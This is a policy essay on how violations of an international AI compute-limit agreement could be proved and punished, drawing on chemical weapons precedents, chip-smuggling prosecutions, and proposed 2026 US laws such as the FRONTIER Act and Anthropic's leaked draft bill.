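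Fact-finding bodies often use a lower standard of proof than courts. UN commissions of inquiry commonly require "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, as did the investigators who attributed chemical attacks in Syria. Their reports can still carry weight in court. The ICJ relied on a UN report about Srebrenica because it was carefully prepared, drew on a wide range of sources and had independent authors.

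Courts are also far too slow to stop a training run. The Corfu Channel judgment came two and a half years after the explosions, and the Srebrenica judgment more than eleven years after the massacre. A treaty body with weeks to act would have to use something closer to the fact-finding standard, perhaps with a fuller hearing afterwards.

A suspected state might refuse to provide evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation from such a refusal or define the refusal itself as a violation. Without such a rule, a government may face few consequences for refusing. When Britain withheld naval orders in the Corfu Channel case, citing secrecy, the ICJ drew no conclusion against it from the refusal.

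Governments may break the law when they collect the evidence themselves. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice unanimously found that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, although it relied on the mines the sweep had found. An agency that hacked into the smelter's computers might likewise obtain usable proof but give the accused government grounds for its own complaint.

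### Whose evidence other governments believe

Most governments will not be able to check a chip log or an intercepted message themselves, so whether they believe it will depend largely on who presents it. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia. It relied on intelligence, laboratory tests of a few samples, and testimony from refugees who described a deadly "yellow rain". Other laboratories, including Britain's at Porton Down, could not confirm the toxins. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that the yellow spots were full of pollen and argued that they were bee droppings.

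Roberts writes that the failed accusation led many American allies to conclude that the United States could not be trusted "to keep the evidence straight". This distrust mattered again in August 1998, when American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after al-Qaeda's attacks on two US embassies. American officials said a secretly collected soil sample contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They did not release the sample for independent testing, and with the factory destroyed, nobody could inspect it in operation. Roberts counts this among the cases in which Washington apparently failed to persuade its critics.

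In both disputes, honest doubts would have been easier to settle if a second laboratory had tested part of the same sample. Independent evidence might still not have persuaded everyone, since some governments had political reasons to doubt the United States.

A compute agreement could have the same trouble with American evidence. Nvidia is an American company, so Beijing would have little reason to trust a log from an Nvidia chip that only American experts had examined. Washington would feel the same about records from a Huawei chip. The working draft on compute verification proposes having several simple devices from separate supply chains compute the same fingerprints, so that each side could rely on its own device and compare the results. Baker and colleagues similarly propose network taps that both sides have vetted, and note that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify.

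### How much doubt to accept

No set of records will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. Let C be the cost of acting against an innocent party and B the benefit of acting against a real violator. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above:

C / (B + C)

If a short inspection does 1 unit of harm to an innocent data centre and exposing a violator brings 10 units of benefit, inspectors should visit whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 9%. A flag from the classifier, which has a 25% chance of being correct, is enough. If sanctions would do 40 units of harm when imposed by mistake and bring the same benefit when imposed correctly, the threshold is 80%. The classifier alone would fall far short of that, but two independent sources that agreed would pass it. A treaty could therefore set a low standard of evidence for inspections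 and higher ones for penalties.

Technical experts can estimate the probability, but B and C depend on what a government fears. A government that expects uncontrolled AI to cause a catastrophe will set B very high and accept many false accusations, while one that expects its rivals to use inspections for spying will set C very high.

The United States and the Soviet Union had this disagreement in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley (2026), in an article for War on the Rocks, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from seismology. Inspections also created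 opportunities for espionage. The talks failed, partly over other issues, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

If each inspection under a compute agreement followed up a separate flag with a 25% chance of being correct, three inspections would have a 58% chance of finding at least one violation, and seven would have an 87% chance. If two independent sources supported every flag, three inspections would almost certainly find one. Better evidence could therefore make it easier for the parties to agree on the number of inspections.

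But that evidence might also expose more secrets. Daley warns that records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, and that future AI systems may extract more information from stored records than today's can. A government might therefore prefer seven visits by inspectors to a permanent tap on its network.

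## What proof can achieve when the violator does not care

Suppose inspectors prove that the hall at the smelter trained a forbidden model and that the government ordered the run. If that government is indifferent to detection, the proof will not make it stop. But the government probably can't make its own AI chips, and its suppliers, lenders and allies may care more than it does. The case for collecting evidence against such a violator is mostly an argument about these other people:

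1. Proof does not change an indifferent violator's aims.
2. The violator depends on people, companies or governments that are not indifferent.
3. Proof changes what they may lawfully do, what they must do, or what they are willing to do.
4. Proof can therefore constrain the violator indirectly.

The claim about aims is true almost by definition, but a government that will train the model whatever happens may still bargain over how to use the model.

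The claim about dependence holds for anyone who needs new frontier chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all of them and dominates the advanced packaging they need, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale. Each refusal matters more when there are fewer suppliers. If proof makes a supplier 90% likely to refuse, a violator has a 10% chance of getting a part that only one company makes. If suppliers decide independently, that chance rises to 27% when three companies could supply the part, as with high-bandwidth memory. With ten cloud providers, the violator has a 65% chance of finding one that will serve it. A government order that binds all ten can therefore do more than leaving each provider to decide for itself.

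The argument also depends on a condition missing from its premises: the others must withhold something the violator cannot replace or do without before it finishes its run. For instance, a chipmaker's refusal to supply chips cannot stop a run on chips the violator already has.

### Chip and cloud suppliers

Between 2016 and September 2020, the American company Applied Materials lawfully sold about $1.4 billion of chip-making equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The US Commerce Department then sent Applied Materials an "is-informed" letter notifying it that certain further sales needed a licence, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. The department cited a risk of military use and did not have to prove that SMIC had broken any rule. Official notice can therefore matter more to a supplier than proof, and proof may matter legally mainly by persuading a government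 to give that notice.

Applied Materials kept sending equipment to SMIC through South Korea, where a subsidiary finished assembling it. It sent or tried to send about $126 million worth between November 2020 and July 2022. The company apparently believed that this took the equipment outside American rules. It also feared that SMIC would turn to competitors, according to internal messages described in Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The Commerce Department rejected the company's legal theory and announced a penalty of about $252 million in February 2026, more than three and a half years after the last shipment.

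A supplier is still much easier to deter than a determined violator, because it has less to gain. If 30% of the price of those shipments was profit, Applied Materials stood to make about $38 million. A 15% chance of the penalty would have cancelled out that profit, although the chance would have to be higher if the company also feared losing a large customer for good.

Suppliers have acted on much weaker evidence than a court would want. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a component made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC notified the US government (DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US*) and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company suspected of ordering on Huawei's behalf, although Sophgo denied any connection (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*). TSMC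 had good reason to act quickly. The Dutch technology site Tweakers, citing Reuters, later reported that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more.

Nvidia acted on even less proof. In May 2025, American investigators asked it for records of its sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed*. The United States has since opened a criminal investigation but has announced no charges. Refusing a suspicious customer costs a chipmaker little when other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

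But even if a supplier quickly refuses to sell, it can be too late. TechInsights' proof ended the supply of TSMC components, but Huawei kept its stockpile, and the components also turned up in a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C. TSMC said they were the same kind that TechInsights had found in 2024 and that it had not made or sold any since then. Notebookcheck reported that Huawei was expected to produce 653,000 of the newer chips, each with two TSMC components.

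Governments can also make suppliers act without proof. Under the US rule of 19 November 2026, chipmakers must presume that many chips made with 16-nanometre or finer processes are restricted unless an approved designer attests otherwise. TSMC has reportedly held back shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checks them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*. A presumption like this can stop a violator before anyone has evidence, but it also delays chips for phones and cars.

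Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report violations. A provider is likely to notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does. Suspicion would fall on the provider as well as the customer unless the provider reported the violation. The duty would give an honest provider a reason to report early, but it would have little effect on one owned by the violating government.

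### Banks, insurers and staff

A bank that sees proof of a violation could refuse the project's payments or call in its loans. An insurer could cancel its cover, which might put the owner in breach of its loan agreement. Both would find this easier once a government had put the company on a sanctions list, because banks routinely check customers against such lists but are poorly equipped to judge a chip log. A new shell company would pass that check until a government listed it too.

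Financial pressure of this kind works best while the project still has to buy things abroad. A state that already has its chips can pay its engineers and electricity company in its own currency and bear the risk of fire without outside insurance.

The violator's staff may have believed the project was legal. If they learn otherwise, some may resign, talk to inspectors or refuse to fix faults. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Employees who share the project's aims probably know what they are building, so they would learn nothing new from proof. Others may fear their own government more than anything a foreign one could do.

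### Governments and courts

Other governments can withhold far more than a company can, but they also have more competing interests. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional documents reported in UDN's *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查*. Approved exports may never ship, and none of these sales broke a treaty. But the Pentagon had publicly listed some of the buyers as linked to the Chinese military, so better evidence about those buyers might not have changed the decision.

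Concern for their reputations might make governments care more about being caught. Finke argues that if the members of an agreement cannot switch off one another's chips, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Proof would be important in such an agreement, because an accusation that nobody believes does little harm to a state's reputation. But a good reputation is most valuable to a state that expects to keep trading with others, and Finke is uncertain whether countries with advanced AI will keep gaining from trade with countries that lack it. If they do not, a violator that finishes its model will depend less on other countries and have less reason to protect its reputation.

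Courts can use the same evidence against people and companies within their reach, but prosecutions usually take much longer than a training run.

### Reassuring the parties that comply

Proof can also affect whether the other members stay in the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust their rivals to do the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses an agreement whose members verify compliance through features built into their chips. The paper predicts that if one member stopped complying, the others would retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves, which would leave everyone in more danger.

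Reassurance means giving compliant members good reason to believe that the others are complying too. Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 10 to a government if its main rival complies and −30 if the rival secretly cheats, while leaving is worth 0. The government should stay only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival is complying.

Suppose a leaked document shows that one of three other members has cheated, but not which one. If all three are equally suspect, the government can be only 67% confident that its rival has complied, so it should leave. If inspectors then trace the violation to one of the smaller members and check the rival's data centres, the government's confidence might rise to 97%. Staying is then worth 8.8, even though one member has certainly cheated.

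Inspectors need to prove both that the violator cheated and that the other members are complying. Compliance is harder to prove, because inspectors have to show that a country has no hidden data centre, while a single photograph may be enough to show that it has one. If an agency investigated only the accused country, the other members would not know whether to trust one another, which is a reason to keep registers and routine inspections going even when the known violator ignores them.

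The same investigation could instead reveal that the main rival is the one cheating. The government then loses all confidence and leaves the agreement sooner than it would have without the proof. Proof that every other member has complied also offers little reassurance when the violator is dangerous on its own. Finke notes that international law allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, though only under strict conditions. Finke thinks one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

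Reassurance has to arrive before governments act on their suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues chose five days for their draft treaty and think even that may be too long. They hope fast rulings will persuade members to wait for a decision before acting on their own.

### Syria and the chemical weapons ban

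Syria is a useful test because investigators repeatedly proved its violations while the government responsible was still in power. In 2013 a suspected sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under American and Russian pressure and to avert military strikes, and gave up the arsenal it declared (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). It declared 26 sites, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, believes there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

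The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether attacks in Syria had involved chemical weapons. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had the job of naming the attackers. It held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2016 and, later, for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate that autumn. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention responded by holding a special session in June 2018, as The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, explains. They gave the job of naming attackers to a new Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW, where Russia has no veto.

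The team has published five reports, the latest of them OPCW (2026), on an attack at Kafr Zeita:

| Report | Attack | Held responsible | Time since attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017: sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018: chlorine, 43 killed | Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |
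| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015: mustard agent | Islamic State | 8 years 5 months |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016: chlorine | Syrian air force | 9 years 3 months |

The team establishes facts, but only the member states can rule that a state has broken the convention. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and its remaining weapons, and to correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to take away Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), left Syria a member with all its obligations. It was the first such penalty for any member, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons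 watchdog* calls it "largely symbolic".

Assad's government called the Saraqib report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. By November 2023 it had still completed none of the three measures. The members then recommended that all states stop supplying Syria with certain chemical ingredients and manufacturing equipment, the first time they had used the convention's power to recommend collective measures (OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023)). In February 2017, Russia and China had vetoed a UN draft resolution that called for similar restrictions and also covered helicopters and their spare parts, according to Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons*. Proof and a vote in a different body eventually produced a supply measure, but it came almost seven years later, was only a recommendation and did not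 mention helicopters.

Real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government gave investigators full access to the country for the first time. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria amended its declaration. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, although 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure before regaining its rights, so in November 2025 the members had changed the test to allow for "any progress made", adding that this set no precedent.

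The Syrian case supports the claim that proof does not change a determined violator's aims. The joint body blamed Syrian forces in 2016, before the attacks on Ltamenah, Khan Shaykhun, Saraqib and Douma. It is harder to tell whether the new team deterred anyone, because all the attacks in its reports took place before it existed, and a list of attacks leaves out those a government decided against.

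Proof also did little to get others to constrain Assad. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so banning its supply could never have worked as well as banning advanced chips might. Russia, the supporter Assad depended on most, rejected the findings and refused to cooperate with the investigators. A country that trained a forbidden model with the support of a major chip producer could be in the same position.

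The other members stayed. The convention had 193 members when it suspended Syria's rights and the same number in November 2023. That July, the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed the last of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared (OPCW, 2023). This fits the reassurance argument but is weak evidence for it, because Syrian chlorine threatened few governments outside the region and most members did not want chemical weapons anyway. By contrast, many members of a compute agreement would be giving up something they badly want.

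### When proof weakens the limit

As Roberts also observed, permanent organisations can partly make up for the short public memory that worried Iklé. In 2016 the OPCW's Council put Syria's chemical programme on the agenda of every regular session until it could confirm that the programme was gone. But an organisation that remembers a violation can't make its members bear the burden of punishing it. A compute violator might also do much of the damage before public memory had time to fade.

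A more serious objection is that some violators are self-sufficient. A country with its own chip factories, or a large enough stockpile, does not need the suppliers who might stop selling to it once they see proof. It can also move its money and hire loyal staff before the violation becomes public. The indirect argument therefore holds best for small and medium-sized countries that import their chips, and least well for the few countries most able to build a dangerous model.

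Proving a violation without responding to it can do harm, because other governments learn how little happens to violators. In the earlier example, a violator gained 100 and a detected violation had a 50% chance of costing it 400, so inspectors had to detect half of all violations to deter it. If a government in the same position sees another country go unpunished and lowers its estimate of the chance of a response to 20%, the required detection rate rises to 125%, even though the inspectors are as good as before. Even certain detection would no longer deter that government.

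In 2001, Roberts worried about what would happen if compliance was not restored in either Iraq or North Korea. Governments might explain away one failure as a special case, but two would suggest that arms control was a "paper tiger". Some treaty members might leave. Others might remain members while secretly developing weapons as a hedge, which Roberts thought could be especially dangerous because the major powers would see little reason to respond.

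Governments that discover a hidden violation could keep it secret while they prepare a response, but the violator's suppliers might continue delivering in the meantime. Governments do not have that option when the violation is already public.

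## National law: reaching companies and individuals

A government has far more power over a company on its own territory than any foreign state does. Its police can enter a data hall, switch off the chips and take them away, even if the managers expected to be caught and did not care. But the police need a legal basis, and a treaty alone seldom provides one.

### What a state has to enact

Treaties bind the states that join them, so a company that trains a model above an agreed ceiling usually commits no offence until its own government writes that ceiling into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make the banned activities crimes, including when its nationals carry them out abroad. The US Congress passed such a law in October 1998, about eighteen months after the convention took effect. It makes possessing chemical weapons a crime, allows the government to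 seize property and seek injunctions, and provides for search warrants when the owner of a site turns inspectors away.

A compute law would need similar powers. The basic offences would be training above the ceiling, keeping a large cluster without declaring it, and knowingly supplying or financing either. Inspectors would need the right to enter sites and copy records. Courts would need the power to order chips seized, and an official would need the power to halt a training run immediately, before any legal dispute is settled.

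Requiring licences for large clusters might save the most time. Investigators could need weeks to prove that the smelter's chips had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could establish in an afternoon that 10,000 chips were standing in an unlicensed hall. If that is already an offence, they can shut the hall down before working out what it was computing.

Companies are likely to challenge inspection powers in court. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found a private contractor to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so it remained unclear whether the government could force a company to cooperate. The paper suggests that chips should record only a few facts for inspectors, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and none of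 the training data. Legislators would do well to settle early whether companies must cooperate, because a company that contests a search during a 29-day training run may only need to keep the case going for a month to finish the run.

The rules also need to outlast a change of government. President Biden used an executive order to require companies to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

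### Fines as a deterrent

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union regulate how developers manage and disclose risks, but do not cap training compute. Their penalties still give some idea of what legislators have been willing to threaten.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure* (2026), the law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, requires incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

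New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act is tougher. It puts extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress whose penalties appear in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

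| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Equivalent revenue at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 10.5 to 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | In force | 3% of turnover | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | 105 minutes for each day |

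Suppose such a company expects a forbidden model to bring in an extra $5 billion. The largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, so the company would still gain $3.5 billion even if it were certain to pay. If it had a 50% chance of being caught and made to pay, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, a fifth of its annual revenue, to deter it.

Daily fines work better the longer a violation lasts. A 29-day run in defiance of a FRONTIER order would cost $290 million if prosecutors counted one violation a day, which is cheap for a $5 billion model. But the order could also forbid the company to use the model afterwards. If the company used it anyway, the fines would reach $3.65 billion after a year and exceed the model's $5 billion value within seventeen months. This assumes that the government keeps renewing the order and that the company ignores any other consequences in the meantime.

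A fine based on turnover has the opposite problem with small firms. The shell company that rented the smelter's chips has no turnover, and it probably could not pay even the EU's €15 million.

### Stopping the company without frightening it

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a company defies one, a judge can jail the people responsible until they comply. Rep. Lori Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the federal attorney general seek injunctions against the largest developers to enforce their auditing duties, and state attorneys general could do the same if they opted in. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI under existing law have already asked for an injunction against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards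 exist.

Withdrawing a licence works mainly through other companies. A cloud provider has good reason to close an unlicensed customer's account if it would otherwise lose its own licence. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed going further with renewable federal charters for AI companies. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Under that rule, a developer determined to carry out a forbidden run would always need the cooperation of a separate company that could lose its own charter. The two companies could still collude, or the same investors could secretly control both.

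Authorities can seize chips without anyone's cooperation. Taking the 10,000 H100s from the smelter would stop the run and cost their owner about $310 million, but it would not recover copies of the model already moved off site. The owner of the chips may also know nothing about the run. A fair law would therefore let an innocent owner reclaim them, though perhaps only after moving them to a declared facility.

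*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes the harshest proposed penalty, a "corporate death penalty" that presumably means forcibly dissolving the company. This would remove a company that no fine could deter, but its engineers could find another employer and might take their methods with them.

### Why managers and suppliers are easier to deter

Companies act through people, and those people usually gain much less from a violation than the company does. Even if the company pays their legal costs, they have to serve any prison sentence themselves. Suppose the director of a forbidden project expects a $2 million bonus and would not willingly go to prison for less than $20 million. A 10% chance of conviction is then enough to cancel out the bonus, even though the company would go ahead knowing it would be fined.

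The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully break an emergency order, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Sanders–Casar bill would set a maximum prison sentence of 20 years, which its sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Personal liability is weakest against founders. Someone who owns a tenth of the company stands to gain $500 million from a model worth $5 billion, assuming the gain goes to the owners, and may also believe that the project will save the world. But founders need engineers, accountants and site managers, who are easier to deter because most of them have no such stake. However, prosecutors have to prove what each of these people knew, and a careful organisation can ensure that few of them know the size of the whole run.

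Suppliers and intermediaries are in a similar position. American prosecutors have brought several cases against people accused of smuggling AI chips to China, and two of these cases show how investigators link individuals to the hardware.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Hsu had falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their destination, and the company had received more than $50 million in transfers from China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company called Sandkyan. Agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

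At the H100 price given in the draft treaty, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips. Running together, they could exceed the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, so even one medium-sized smuggling operation could matter a great deal to a government enforcing a low limit.

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. One defendant was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on to China. To satisfy inspectors, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers, and cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. When they announced the case, two defendants were under arrest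 and the third was a fugitive.

In both cases, much of the evidence came from ordinary paperwork, payments and packaging, and nobody needed to understand what the chips were computing. Both cases came too late to stop the first shipments, so their main value is probably in deterring other dealers. It is hard to say how well they do that, since smugglers charge high prices partly to cover the risk.

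### The American proposals of 2026

Congress has not passed any of the current bills on frontier AI, and the bills differ a good deal on who could stop a company and what evidence they would need.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) criticizes a further ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with any of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as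 well as intentional ones.

This breadth partly helps against a company that doesn't care about being caught, because a ban on funding would also threaten banks and investors that have much more to lose than the developer. But threats work best on people who can tell when they are about to break the law, and a manager can't easily tell when the offence depends on what a system "could lead to". A compute ceiling is clearer, but it would also criminalise large runs that turn out to be harmless.

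Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has long called for an AI agency, supports that part of the bill and thinks a pause of several years might be necessary. But he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that China would not comply with such rules and that American companies would fall behind. The bill would make international agreements and export controls official US policy, but this answers the objection only if other countries can be persuaded to comply or prevented from building superintelligence.

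The FRONTIER Act, whose main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is narrower. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A provisional order could take effect on a preliminary finding and would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding.

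The bill has some odd gaps as a way of enforcing a compute limit. It applies only to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not cover the smelter's run of 10²⁵. Judging by the figures Anthropic disclosed in December, it would not cover most of the models the company released in 2026 either. Trahan's summary mentions a power for a new commerce official to raise the threshold but none to lower it, even though the threshold would need to fall as algorithms improve. Orders under the bill also expire, so the government would have to make a new finding about four times a year to maintain a permanent ceiling. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Stronger state laws would also survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text had not appeared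 by the end of the month.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make it harder for officials to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet casualty and damage thresholds much like those in the FRONTIER Act.

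Other bills would provide for the quick shutdown of AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to turn their systems off, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

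The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method.

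Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, notes that the companies say only that they "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. They use the word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. The accord may help companies that want to be careful and worry that their rivals won't be, but it gives the government no way to stop a company that changes its mind.

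Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so any of these bills would probably need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### Stopping first or going to court first

Much of the argument over Anthropic's draft concerns how much the government should have to prove before it can halt a model. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the standard "absurdly high". The agency would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would not defer to the agency's judgement and would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin adds that the draft appears to stop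 states from using their own courts to suspend dangerous models, so passing it could leave the public less protected than it is now.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He said the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are ordinary risks, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He pointed out that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He would let the government stop the model first and argue about it afterwards.

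Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. The Pentagon banned the company in February, and on 12 June US export controls forced it to cut off access to two models. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Even Mowshowitz thinks the government handled the June action badly and damaged America's reputation as a supplier.

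A slow procedure can be as bad as none against an open violator, though. Suppose an auditor recognises the danger on the first day of a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s and takes the permitted 72 hours to report it. If the Commerce Department then spends two weeks preparing its case and a judge needs another ten days, the order would arrive on day 28. A provisional order issued on the day of the report would come with 25 days of the run left.

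The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise. After the order, the developer could get an expedited hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it, and could then go to court. A compute law could make the hearing simpler, because a judge would decide whether the run had exceeded a FLOP limit or whether the cluster had a licence, rather than predict whether an unfinished model might kill 50 people. A mistaken order would still be expensive for an honest company, so the government might have to compensate those it wrongly shuts down.

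### When the government is on the violator's side

All of these powers belong to the government of the country where the company operates. If that government wants the model, it can refuse to pass the law, grant the company an exemption or tell its prosecutors not to pursue the case. Other states may hold it responsible for failing to act, but they can't send their own police into the country.

National authorities can prosecute people who travel or do business abroad. A foreign indictment may lead an engineer to avoid countries where they could be arrested, and can make a chip dealer in a third country refuse the next order. But it does not bring a defendant to trial if the host country won't hand them over.

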